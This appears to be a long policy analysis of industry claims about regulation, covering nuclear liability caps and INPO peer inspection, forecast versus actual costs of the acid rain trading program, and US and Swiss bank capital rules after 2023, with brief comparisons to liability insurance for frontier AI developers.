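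By 1975, when the Act was up for renewal, utilities and their suppliers no longer agreed on whether they would continue without it. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, reported that some utilities would still order reactors. Suppliers were much less willing to go on. Ingersoll-Rand, which made key components, said it would have to withdraw. Fred R. Rippy, Inc., which made very small parts and believed it was their only supplier, said it would probably stop bidding. Other suppliers had put clauses in their contracts that let them cancel if the Act lapsed.

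The suppliers' threat to leave is more credible than the utilities'. A utility that abandons a half-built plant loses most of what it has spent, which could be hundreds of millions of dollars. A firm that sells the plant a few thousand dollars' worth of bolts loses almost nothing by leaving, yet without the Act a court might hold it liable for the whole accident. In the earlier notation, its V is close to its π(0), so even a small rise in risk is enough to make it leave.

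Duke Power, a utility in the Carolinas, gave both answers. In 1975 it wrote to Congress that nuclear power could not play its essential role unless Congress renewed the Act. In September 1976 its vice president, W. S. Lee, testified in McMillan's court that he would recommend going ahead even without the Act, although he doubted that all the suppliers and investors would follow. Each answer suited its audience. Congress was deciding whether to keep the cap, while in court people who lived near two Duke plants were asking McMillan to strike it down. They had standing only if the plants depended on the cap. McMillan found that the plants did, because without the Act Duke would probably struggle to get financing and supplies.

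Japan provides a better test, because its law does not cap what a nuclear operator owes. Japanese utilities built more than fifty reactors anyway. But the law protects suppliers by making the operator alone liable, and the utilities may have expected the government to rescue them, as it did after the Fukushima accident of 2011. American suppliers therefore probably would have refused to take part without protection from liability. American utilities could probably have done without a cap if the law had protected their suppliers, although the US industry still calls the Act a prerequisite for new reactors.

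### State safety rules and state juries

The 1954 law also gave the companies a single safety regulator. States could set electricity prices and decide whether they needed another power station, but only the federal government could regulate a reactor's radiation hazards. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste, and Pacific Gas and Electric sued.

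In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. et al. v. State Energy Resources Conservation* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld California's ban on new reactors. California had argued that plants with nowhere to send their waste might become expensive to run, and the Court accepted that the ban's purpose was economic. It would have struck down a ban based on safety, so a state can apparently keep reactors out if it does so for economic reasons. Tarlock (1983), a law professor, approved of the result but complained that the Court had given little useful guidance on preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law.

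A year later the Court decided *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*. Plutonium from a Kerr-McGee fuel plant in Oklahoma had contaminated Karen Silkwood, a laboratory worker, and a jury awarded her estate $10 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. The company argued that punitive damages under state law amounted to state regulation of nuclear safety. The Court disagreed, five to four, partly because Congress had written the Price-Anderson Act on the assumption that victims could sue under state law. So federal law shielded nuclear companies from state inspectors but still let juries punish them under state law. Congress restricted punitive damages in 1988, though Arceneaux and colleagues say it is still unclear how many cases the restriction covers. Anthropic has since appealed to the nuclear precedent in the debate over preempting state AI laws.

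### Subsidy and carelessness

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because without it the companies would have to pay for more of the harm they might do, or buy insurance against it. A rough measure of its yearly value per reactor is

p × (D − C)

where p is the yearly chance of an accident that exceeds the cap, D is the damage it would do and C is the cap. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of core damage at 5 percent over ten years. If that figure is for the whole US fleet of 94 reactors, it works out at about 1 in 19,000 per reactor per year. Suppose that one such accident in ten is as bad as Fukushima, which they say did more than $200 billion of damage. The subsidy is then 1 in 190,000 times $184 billion, or about $1 million per reactor per year.

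Published estimates of the subsidy vary because nobody knows p precisely. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was $600,000. A large reactor produces electricity worth several hundred million dollars a year, so a subsidy near the lower estimates would hardly affect a decision to build.

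A company that does not pay for all the harm it causes may also take less care. McMillan thought the Act encouraged irresponsibility, and he ruled it unconstitutional partly for that reason. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned his ruling in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978). Chief Justice Burger answered that the cap left the licensing process as strict as before, and that the utility might well suffer the largest loss in an accident. He also thought a guaranteed fund of $560 million was a fair substitute for victims' right to sue a company that might soon run out of money. The Act also made operators give up most of their legal defenses after a serious accident, so victims would not have to prove fault.

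Nine months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The cleanup cost about $973 million, while insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. This supports Burger's point about the utility's own losses, but only for an accident that does little harm outside the plant. At Fukushima, damage to the public alone came to more than $90 billion, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service.

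The way the pool divides the bill may weaken owners' incentive to prevent accidents more than the cap does. Above $500 million, a careless owner pays no more per reactor than any other owner. If the owner of a single reactor spends money to prevent a $5 billion accident there, it saves $47.4 million of the pool's bill, while the other owners save nearly $4.5 billion. Liability therefore gives owners less reason to worry about their own plants than about all the other plants combined.

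### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The accident at Three Mile Island gave the utilities another reason to worry about each other's plants, because it turned the public against reactors everywhere. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, spend a week or two at a plant watching people work, then grade the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the chief executives of all the member companies at an annual meeting.

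Bad grades also cost money. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up a plant after an accident, and the only insurer that sells it is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together. The insurer requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* uses more than a hundred interviews to explain how an industry with appalling safety practices reformed itself. The main reason, which gives the book its title, was that another serious accident at any plant could ruin all the companies, so each was hostage to the worst operator. Executives who could ignore an inspector's report also cared what their peers thought of them, and nobody wanted to have the lowest grade at the annual meeting. It probably helped that most utilities had monopolies in separate territories, so they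 could share what they learned without helping a competitor.

Peer pressure failed at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there in December 1984, according to the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, and a year later it found that the decline had continued. On at least two occasions, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at the same time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, and others played video games.

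In March 1987, more than two years after INPO had reported the decline, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down. The shutdown lasted about two years and cost Philadelphia Electric around $250 million. The company retrained its operators before restarting the reactors. The NRC later fined it only $1.25 million, though this was the largest fine in the agency's history. INPO's president, Zack Pate, called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation," and Philadelphia Electric's chairman and president both left in 1988.

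Rees concludes that INPO could persuade companies because they knew the NRC could close their plants. The Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) is more critical, quoting an NRC official's complaint from 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure and left the companies to regulate themselves. No US power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. But in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years without INPO or the NRC catching it.

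### Construction costs and the new rules

Nuclear companies have long blamed the NRC for the cost of reactors, and they are partly right. After Three Mile Island, the agency demanded changes to plants already under construction, so builders had to redo finished work while high interest rates made delays expensive.

Regulation explains only part of the increase, however. In a 2020 study of five decades of US cost data, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules accounted for only some of the growth in the cost of containment buildings. On recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. The NRC still bears some responsibility, since some of the extra supervision was there to satisfy its inspectors.

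The companies building the two newest US reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, caused several of the project's problems themselves. Construction began before the detailed design was complete, and Westinghouse, the main contractor, went bankrupt partway through. The reactors started up in 2023 and 2024 and cost about $35 billion, against an early estimate of $14 billion.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules, with drafts due in early 2026 and final versions by November 2026. The order set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and told the agency to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm. The next month Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chairman. Faster decisions could make reactors cheaper without making them less safe. But if Rees is right, INPO would also lose influence if plant managers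 came to doubt that the NRC would ever shut down their plants.

### Insurance for frontier AI

Some researchers want to adapt this system for AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), for example, calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines, though it grants that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear. Illinois legislators have considered a bill to limit AI developers' liability.

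Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurance makes companies safer. Insurance alone tends to make a company less careful, because the company loses less in an accident. An insurer can offset this by inspecting its customers, charging the risky ones more and refusing to cover the worst. Trout expects this to work best for rare catastrophes, which companies tend to underestimate and often could not pay for in full. He finds that frontier developers have both problems, and that their race for customers discourages spending on safety.

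Trout's remedy resembles the utilities' own insurer. The government would require the few largest AI developers to carry insurance, for catastrophes only, from one specialized insurer, ideally one they owned together. No developer could use an insurer that it alone owned. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, although he says his employer did not fund the research.

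Like the reactor owners of 1979, frontier developers share a reputation that a disaster at one company would damage. A disaster would be harder to define for AI, however. Instruments can measure a release of radiation, whereas *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) foresees disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each kind would need. A pool of AI developers would also have far fewer members. If five developers had to promise the $15 billion that the owners of 95 reactors now promise, each would have to promise $3 billion, which Google could pay much more easily than a young company could.

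Developers also compete for the same customers, so a company that told the others how its safeguards had failed might reveal how its models work. And no US agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors. A developer could ignore a bad grade from its peers for years, as Philadelphia Electric did, but there would be no regulator to shut it down.

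## Acid rain rules: predicted and actual compliance costs

Electric utilities' warnings about acid rain rules are easier to check than the nuclear industry's warnings, because Congress passed the rules anyway and economists then calculated what they cost. Congress capped nuclear liability before anyone could find out whether the companies would have quit without a cap.

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which turns into acid in the atmosphere and can fall in rain hundreds of miles away. During the 1980s members of Congress introduced more than 70 bills to reduce these emissions. Some would have forced power plants to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from the exhaust gas. The Reagan administration firmly opposed the bills, and none passed. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush's administration backed a more flexible design, which became Title IV of the Clean Air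 Act Amendments of 1990.

### A cap and a market

From 2000 the law limited power plants to 8.95 million tons of sulphur dioxide a year, about half of what they emitted in 1980. The government divided this total into one-ton allowances and gave almost all of them to existing plants for free. A plant had to surrender one allowance for every ton it emitted, and could sell spare ones or save them for later. A looser first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered the 263 dirtiest generating units.

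Monitors measured each plant's emissions continuously, and a plant without enough allowances owed a fine of $2,000 for each excess ton. The fine was far more than an allowance usually cost, so plants had little reason to cheat. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, put compliance at nearly 100 percent.

Suppose two plants each emit 10,000 tons and receive 6,000 allowances. Plant A can cut its emissions for $100 a ton by burning different coal, while plant B needs a scrubber, at $500 a ton. If each cuts its own 4,000 tons, A spends $400,000 and B spends $2 million. But A could cut one more ton and sell the spare allowance to B for $300. Each plant would be $200 better off, and total emissions would stay the same. If they do this 4,000 times, A makes all the cuts and the total cost falls from $2.4 million to $800,000, without the regulator having to know which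 plant can cut more cheaply.

The free allowances also compensated the utilities. At $150 each, a year's allowances under the final cap would be worth about $1.3 billion, although policymakers assumed that state price control would pass this value on to customers.

### The forecasts and the bill

In September 1989 Edward Addison, president of the utility Southern Company, testified to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Edison Electric Institute. Weiss and Kong's *Fool Me Twice, Shame on Me* quotes him as saying the acid rain provisions could cost customers $5.5 billion a year until 2000 and $7.1 billion a year in the decade after. He added that these calculations "underestimate the rate shock that would actually occur." The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected lower costs.

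| | Forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost, first phase (government consultants, 1990) | $450–860 million | $726–832 million in 1995 |
| Yearly cost, full program in 2010 (EPA, 1990) | $2.3–5.9 billion | $1.0–1.4 billion |
| Yearly cost, full program (industry, 1989) | $7.1 billion | $1.0–1.4 billion |
| Cost of the last ton cut, full program (EPA, 1990) | $579–760 | $291 |
| Price of an allowance, first phase (various) | $250–400 | $65 to just over $200 |

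The later figures come mainly from *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000) and *Ex Post Evaluation of Tradable Permits* (Ellerman, 2003). The figures for 2010 are also projections, but economists made them after seeing how the program worked in practice. A later EPA estimate of about $3 billion a year is higher, perhaps because it uses later prices or covers more than sulphur. The industry's forecast was five to seven times the economists' projections and more than twice the EPA's later figure.

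*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) classifies the government's forecast of total compliance costs for the first phase as accurate, because utilities built costly scrubbers early and cut emissions more than they had to.

Supporters of regulation have exaggerated how far forecasts overestimated the costs. In 1997 a White House official said the cuts had cost "less than a tenth of the price that was predicted," Public Utilities Fortnightly reported. The head of the EPA compared an industry forecast of $1,500 per allowance with a price at the time of less than $100. Smith, Platt and Ellerman object in *The cost of reducing utility S02 emissions* that such comparisons mix different kinds of cost. When allowances are plentiful, their price can fall below the average cost of cutting a ton, because the price leaves out money already spent on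 scrubbers. Early forecasts of the average cost under the full program were $225 to $500 a ton, and the actual average in the first phase was about $200.

Allowance prices also varied widely over time. They passed $1,200 in 2005, when utilities expected a tighter cap, and fell to 56 cents at the 2012 auction, after court rulings and new regulations had ruined the market.

Addison's "rate shock" looks small even in his own industry's study. The study's low-cost case projected that average electricity prices would rise by 3.2 percent between 1990 and 2009, and by up to 13.1 percent in some coal-burning states, according to the Center for American Progress' *Groundhog Days*. *Groundhog Days* notes that prices in most states turned out lower than the study predicted, but this is a poor test because deregulation and cheaper fuel transport also pushed prices down. Still, an increase of a few percent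 in customers' bills was never likely to drive utilities out of business, especially when state commissions usually let them recover their costs.

About 3 percent of the first-phase units complied by closing. By the end of 1999, the first-phase units had together cut emissions by twice as much as the law required, and their spare allowances were saved for use under the stricter cap that followed.

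The program's benefits would have exceeded its costs even if the industry's cost predictions had been right. Schmalensee and Stavins report later estimates of the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year. Nearly all of this comes from people breathing fewer fine particles, which few had counted as a benefit in 1990.

### Cheap coal and free choice

The cheapest low-sulphur coal in the United States comes from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana, far from most power plants. Congress loosened rail freight regulation in 1976 and 1980, and the average charge for hauling this coal to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Some plants would have switched to this coal without an acid rain law. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early emissions cuts to the railroads and the rest to the acid rain program.

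Engineers also did better than forecasters expected. Plants could burn a mixture with 40 percent low-sulphur coal, while early estimates had assumed 5 percent. Scrubbers removed about 95 percent of the sulphur instead of 80 to 85 percent, and the cost of scrubbing halved. Utilities added 28 scrubbers to existing units, fewer than the 37 the EPA had predicted.

Carlson and colleagues calculated what the full program would cost in 2010 under different assumptions, in billions of 1995 dollars.

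| | Same emission limit for every plant | Perfect trading |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 coal prices and technology | 2.67 | 1.90 |
| 1995 coal prices, projected 2010 technology | 1.82 | 1.04 |

The cost falls by $1.63 billion from the most expensive case to the cheapest. Trading accounts for about half of the drop, and cheaper coal and better technology account for the other half.

Actual trading saved less. Carlson and colleagues found that it saved nothing in 1995 and 1996 compared with a limit on each unit, while Ellerman and his colleagues at MIT estimated that it saved about $350 million a year. *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, by Chan, Chupp and colleagues, estimated that the program saved $200 million in 2002 compared with a uniform standard. Trading also moved pollution toward the more crowded East. An earlier version of the study found that this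 made health damage $2.4 billion higher in 2002 than if plants had kept to their own allowances.

The law's design probably helped most by letting firms choose how to cut emissions. Carlson and colleagues estimate that forcing plants to install scrubbers would have cost almost $1.6 billion a year more than perfect trading. A plant with a compulsory scrubber would have gained little from cheap low-sulphur coal. The fall in rail charges was luck for lawmakers, but utilities could take advantage of it only because the law let them.

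### Forecasts for other rules

The acid rain program's result may have been a fluke. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared forecasts with later cost studies for 28 rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. The other 11 forecasts were accurate or impossible to judge.

Their 1999 version, which covered 25 rules, explains the method. They used only regulators' forecasts, because they expected industry's to be biased, and counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost was within 25 percent of it or inside its stated range. For 19 rules from the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), they also compared forecast and actual costs per unit, such as a ton of pollution. The per-unit forecasts were too high for six rules, too low for six and accurate for seven.

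Total costs were often low because the rules achieved less than planned, so low spending does not show that the rules were inexpensive to meet. OSHA's consultant expected three steel firms to spend $91 million to meet a rule on coke oven fumes, but they spent $5 million to $7 million, largely because they did not fully comply. OSHA also expected companies to spend $150 million on equipment to reduce lead in factory air. They spent $20 million and relied on hygiene and protective gear, and in 1994 the air still contained more lead than the rule allowed.

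Later reviews reach the same conclusion about total costs, but they also show that regulators misjudge benefits. According to the Cato Institute's *Presume Much*, a review of further environmental rules by the research group Resources for the Future found that regulators had overestimated the benefits of ten out of 22 by at least a quarter and underestimated those of six. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022), commenting on the EPA's later reappraisal of its mercury rule, warns that cost forecasts are especially uncertain in the energy sector.

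Researchers have checked industry's own forecasts less often. A 1980 study by a consulting firm found that the EPA tended to overestimate the cost of pollution equipment and that industry overestimated it by somewhat more. The gap was much wider for California's rule on low-emission cars. In 1994 the state regulator predicted an extra cost of $114 per car, while the industry predicted $788. The regulator's 1998 survey found that the actual extra cost was $83.

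### Why firms overestimate

A firm that opposes a rule benefits from a high estimate of compliance costs, but it can also overestimate them honestly. Before the rule is final, the firm has little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way to comply, so it quotes the price of equipment already on sale. That search becomes worth paying for once the rule is law. When US regulators were setting a limit for a pesticide residue in beef, one estimate was that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. After the limit took effect, farmers found other solutions and had to destroy only three.

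Delay also makes cost forecasts look less accurate than they were. If a firm's protests postpone a rule by five years, engineers have five more years to find a cheaper method, and the forecast might have been right had the rule taken effect on its original date.

Regulators get much of their data from industry, so their cost estimates can repeat industry's errors. They often have to show a court that firms can meet a rule with existing technology, which favors cautious estimates. Companies complain when an estimate is too low, but nobody has the same reason to complain when it is too high. Agencies also soften rules late in the process and don't always update the cost estimate to match.

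Invention cannot fully explain why forecasts of compliance costs tend to be too high. Engineers also improve public projects such as railways and weapons, yet cost forecasts for those tend to be too low. The people who make those forecasts usually want the project to go ahead. By the same logic, a firm that expects a rule to hurt its rivals may understate the cost of complying.

### Costs that the studies miss

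Some rules cost more than regulators expect. In 1988 the EPA estimated that banning the pesticide aldicarb would cost $135 million. The substitutes worked badly on potatoes, and the resulting spread of a virus may have cost more than $100 million on that crop alone, so the EPA allowed aldicarb again in some places. Ontario underestimated the total cost of monitoring industrial waste water by only 14 percent, but electric power companies paid almost twice what it had predicted for them.

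Most of these studies count what firms spend on equipment and operations. They leave out managers' time, delayed products and forgone investments, and surveys can't measure what a rule cost companies that were never founded. Economic models from 1990 put the long-run cost of regulation to society at 30 to 50 percent above direct spending, but nobody has tested such models against real outcomes. Studies of factories differ even on whether the true cost is above or below reported spending. One study of the steel industry found hidden costs many times the reported spending, while another, of 11 industries, found that savings elsewhere offset part of that spending.

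The comparisons are also limited to rules that governments adopted. Congress rejected the scrubber bills of the 1980s, so nobody knows whether the forecasts for one of them, $7.9 billion to $11.5 billion a year, were right. If legislators drop the rules that really would be ruinous, the rules that pass will make industry look more alarmist than it is. But legislators also drop rules that only look ruinous, which should leave a larger share of underestimated costs among the rest. Market-based rules are overrepresented too. They make up eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 version, and regulators overestimated the cost of at least seven of them.

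### Checking a cost claim

An outsider should first check which version of a rule a forecast covers. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $6.2 billion a year for an earlier Senate bill on sulphur, which is a poor guide to the cost of the law that passed. The Environmental Defense Fund (2010) quotes a Business Roundtable forecast of $104 billion, but that seems to cover the whole 1990 Act. It also matters whether a figure is a yearly cost or a total, whether it is an average or the cost of the last ton, and how it compares with the industry's revenue. A cost of $7 billion would add only a few percent to electricity bills, though the figure sounds unbearable on its own.

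The forecast should also count only the costs the rule adds to what firms would spend anyway, and assume that firms will choose the cheapest method. The sulphur experience is a poor guide if no cheap method is available. The Cato Institute argues that the conditions that made sulphur cuts cheap do not apply to carbon dioxide.

An outsider should also ask whether the firm or its customers would pay. The claim is more believable if the firm has told its investors the same thing, since it can get into trouble for misleading them. The firm should also publish its assumptions and name a date by which others can check the result. The same questions apply to banks' forecasts of reduced lending and to a trade association's estimate of what preempting state AI laws would save.

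## Bank capital: US banks since 2023 and UBS in Switzerland

Capital requirements set how much of a bank's funding must come from its shareholders. Banks warn that raising them will make loans scarcer and more expensive, much as utilities warned that acid rain rules would raise electricity bills. After several banks failed in March 2023, the US and Swiss governments both tried to raise the requirements for their largest banks. By early December 2026, US banks had turned the planned increase into a planned cut, while UBS, Switzerland's one remaining global bank, was close to losing its fight against the Swiss increase.

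### What capital does

A bank pays for its loans and other assets with deposits, borrowed money and capital. Capital is shareholders' money, which, unlike the rest, the bank does not have to repay. The bank can lend it out, although news reports often describe it as cash set aside. Capital protects depositors because shareholders take the first losses when loans go bad. The most reliable kind is Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) capital, which is mainly profits the bank has kept and money it raised by selling shares.

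Regulators set the requirement as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts safe assets for less than risky ones. Under the basic US method, for example, $100 of sound mortgages counts as $50 (Labonte and Scott 2023, *Bank Capital Requirements*).

A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of assets, or $60 billion after risk weighting. The assets earn $3.6 billion a year after running costs, and the bank pays 3 percent interest on its deposits and debt. The table shows what happens, before taxes, when the CET1 requirement rises from 10 to 12 percent.

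| | 10 percent requirement | 12 percent requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits and debt | $94.0 billion | $92.8 billion |
| CET1 capital | $6.0 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Capital left after a $7 billion loss | None; $1.0 billion short | $0.2 billion |
| Interest paid each year | $2.82 billion | $2.78 billion |
| Profit each year | $0.78 billion | $0.82 billion |
| Return on equity | 13.0 percent | 11.3 percent |

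With the lower requirement, a $7 billion loss leaves the bank unable to repay everyone, while with the higher one it barely survives. Its profit also rises slightly with the higher requirement because it pays less interest, but shareholders have put in 20 percent more money, so they earn less on each dollar.

If shareholders still insist on a 13 percent return, the bank needs another $120 million a year, or 0.12 percent of its assets. In theory they should accept less, because their bank is now safer. But Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, granted in his speech *The Next Steps on Capital* (Barr 2024) that equity is more expensive than debt in practice. He attributed this partly to deposit insurance and other government support, which let banks borrow cheaply. So part of what a bank loses when its capital requirement rises is a public subsidy.

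A regulator can get the same result without changing the percentage. If it decides that the invented bank's assets are riskier than it thought and counts them as $72 billion, a 10 percent requirement also comes to $7.2 billion. The US plan of 2023 worked this way.

### Why banks cannot escape

A bank needs a license to take deposits, deposit insurance to help prevent runs, and a central bank that will lend to it if a run happens. Governments provide or control all of these, and meeting capital rules is one of the conditions. In September 2008 the investment banks Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley voluntarily accepted stricter supervision by becoming bank holding companies, because they wanted secure access to the Federal Reserve's loans.

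Banks therefore seldom threaten to stop being banks. But they can give up a line of business to investment funds and mortgage companies that face looser rules, and a bank with operations in many countries can threaten to move its headquarters. US banks have mostly warned that business would go elsewhere, while discussion in Switzerland has been about UBS itself leaving.

### The Basel III endgame

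The Basel Committee, in which bank regulators from around the world agree on common standards, rewrote its capital rules after the 2008 crisis. Bankers call the last part, from December 2017, the "Basel III endgame." It limits banks' use of their own models to measure risk, because a bank can design a model that lowers its capital requirement. The standards have no legal force in a country until that country adopts them.

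US regulators proposed their version on July 27, 2023. It covered banks with over $100 billion in assets, a group that had included the three large banks that failed that spring. The Federal Reserve (2023) estimated that the proposal would raise these banks' CET1 requirements by 16 percent overall. Most already had enough capital, according to the FDIC, which insures US deposits. Labonte and Scott report that only five holding companies would have been short of capital. Banks would have had until July 2028 to comply fully.

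The banks' trade groups ran television advertisements against the plan, some during football games. They also prepared to sue. In September 2023 they wrote to the regulators that the plan relied on data the public could not see, which would be grounds for a court to throw the plan out, and they retained Eugene Scalia, a lawyer who had beaten financial regulators before. Latham & Watkins' *Barr Speech on the Basel Endgame* (2024) reports that more than 97 percent of the 356 comment letters the firm considered material contained criticism of the plan.

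The banks had a fair complaint about the size of the increase. The Basel Committee had not intended the endgame to raise overall capital much, and the US version was stricter than the international one in some areas, including mortgages. The banks also had allies who were easier to sympathize with, including wind and solar developers. These developers raise money by selling banks stakes that come with tax credits, and the plan could have quadrupled the risk weight on those stakes. Other critics said that more expensive mortgages would hurt first-time buyers and minority communities.

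In September 2024 Barr announced "broad and material changes" to the plan. He would cut the risk weights on mortgages to the international level, reduce the weight on the renewable energy stakes to 100 percent, and exempt banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets from most of the plan. Capital requirements for the largest banks would rise by 9 percent.

The regulators never formally proposed this version. Donald Trump won the presidential election that November, and early in 2025 Barr stepped down as vice chair but stayed on as a governor. Trump gave the post to Michelle Bowman, who had voted against the 2023 plan. In March 2026 she put forward a package that would reduce the largest banks' requirements by 4.8 percent.

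### Making sense of the percentages

The increases of 16, 19, 9 and 1.6 percent quoted in press reports differ because they cover different banks, kinds of capital and sets of rules, even though they seem to describe the same rule. Tier 1 capital is CET1 plus preferred shares and similar instruments. The "largest banks" in the table are the eight US banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, plus a few other big international banks.

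| Change in requirement | Kind of capital | Banks | Rules included |
|---|---|---|---|
| +16% | CET1 | Over $100 billion in assets | 2023 endgame plan |
| +19% | CET1 | Largest banks | 2023 endgame plan |
| +9% | Tier 1 | Over $100 billion in assets | 2023 endgame plan |
| +9% | CET1 | The eight only | Barr's 2024 plan: endgame and surcharge |
| +1.4% | CET1 | Largest banks | 2026 endgame plan |
| +1.6% | Apparently Tier 1 | Largest banks | 2026 endgame plan |
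| −2.4% | CET1 | Largest banks | 2026 endgame and surcharge plans |
| −4.8% | CET1 | Largest banks | The same, plus stress test changes |

The two 9 percent figures are unrelated. The 1.6 percent figure comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), and the 1.4 percent figure for CET1 comes from Federal Reserve staff.

The surcharge is extra capital that the eight banks need because of the damage they could do. The stress test is a yearly simulation of a severe recession, and the worse a bank does in it, the more capital it needs. The staff memo by Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026), *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, breaks down the net cut. The endgame adds 1.4 percent, the smaller surcharge takes off 3.8, and the stress test changes take off 4.3 and add back 1.9:

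1.4 − 3.8 − 4.3 + 1.9 = −4.8

Part of the 4.3 percent comes from the staff removing most of the overlap between the old stress test and the new endgame rules, which would both have required banks to hold capital against trading losses and mishaps such as fraud. The staff expected the total capital required for these risks to stay about the same. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* puts the 4.8 percent at about $42.1 billion.

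Barr's 9 percent included the surcharge, so it is fairly compared with the 2.4 percent cut. By that measure, the figure for the largest banks went from a 19 percent increase in 2023 to a 9 percent increase in 2024, and then to the 2.4 percent cut.

The Federal Reserve finalized the stress test changes on September 30, 2026, by a vote of six to one (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The endgame and surcharge rules were still proposals in early December. Bowman told Congress on December 1 that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). The advocacy group Better Markets has sued her and the Federal Reserve, alleging that she met secretly with the heads of large banks to shape the rules. Bowman and the Federal Reserve want the judge to dismiss the case because the rules are not final (Perera 2026, *Fed Says Better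 Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

### The case for and against the cut

The ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) reports that Barr was the only governor to vote against the March 2026 package. In his 2024 speech, he had argued that capital lets banks keep lending when the economy is in trouble, while accepting that it has costs, which banks can pass on to borrowers.

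Supporters of high requirements point to the 2008 financial crisis, which led hundreds of US banks to fail and even more to take government help. They can also point to the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which had lost heavily on bonds. The rules let it leave those losses out of its regulatory capital. The 2023 plan would have required every bank with over $100 billion in assets to count such losses. The 2026 package also does so, though it gives banks five years to adjust.

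Bowman argues mainly that excessive requirements on safe lending have driven it out of banks. She has a point about mortgages, and if lending moves to firms that regulators barely supervise, the next crisis may start there. The staff add that large banks have more than doubled their capital since the 2008 crisis, and that the new requirements would be at least as strict as those before the pandemic. Barr had also planned to stop the surcharge from rising with the economy, as it had even for banks whose share of the economy had not increased.

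The staff were less convincing about the risks. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) records Vice Chair Philip Jefferson asking how the package would affect the chance of bank failures. An economist replied that one part of it could raise the chance of failures and of wider crises "by an immaterial amount." Jefferson, who still voted for the package, also asked whether short-term funding, the kind most likely to be withdrawn in a panic, now tends to be withdrawn faster. The staff had not studied this, although the package gives such funding less weight in the surcharge.

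The 2023 plan never took effect, so no one can check the banks' forecast that it would sharply reduce lending. Barr estimated that it would raise the cost of funding an average portfolio of loans by at most 0.03 percentage points, or $90 a year on a $300,000 mortgage. Most of the extra capital was for trading. Barr had reasons to choose a low figure, but a bank that expected a large effect on ordinary loans would have had to explain why his estimate was so far off.

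### Switzerland after Credit Suisse

In March 2023 Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, was days from failing when the government arranged for UBS to buy it. That left UBS as the country's only global bank. Its balance sheet is roughly twice Switzerland's annual GDP, and no other Swiss bank is big enough to rescue it.

The government's main proposal concerns the foreign companies that UBS owns through its Swiss parent bank. If one of them loses value, the parent takes the loss. UBS currently has to back these subsidiaries with CET1 capital worth about 45 percent of their value. It can cover about another 17 percent with AT1 bonds, which a bank can write off or turn into shares in a crisis.

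Suppose the parent values a subsidiary at $10 billion and has to write off $8 billion of it. If CET1 capital backs 45 percent of the subsidiary's value, it absorbs the first $4.5 billion of the loss. AT1 bonds might cover some of the remaining $3.5 billion, but whatever they don't cover reduces the capital that protects the rest of the bank. With full backing, the parent could lose the whole subsidiary, or sell it cheaply in an emergency, without weakening the Swiss business. Officials say Credit Suisse could not do this.

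The proposal went through several versions.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | The government proposes 100 percent CET1 backing and tighter treatment of software and tax credits |
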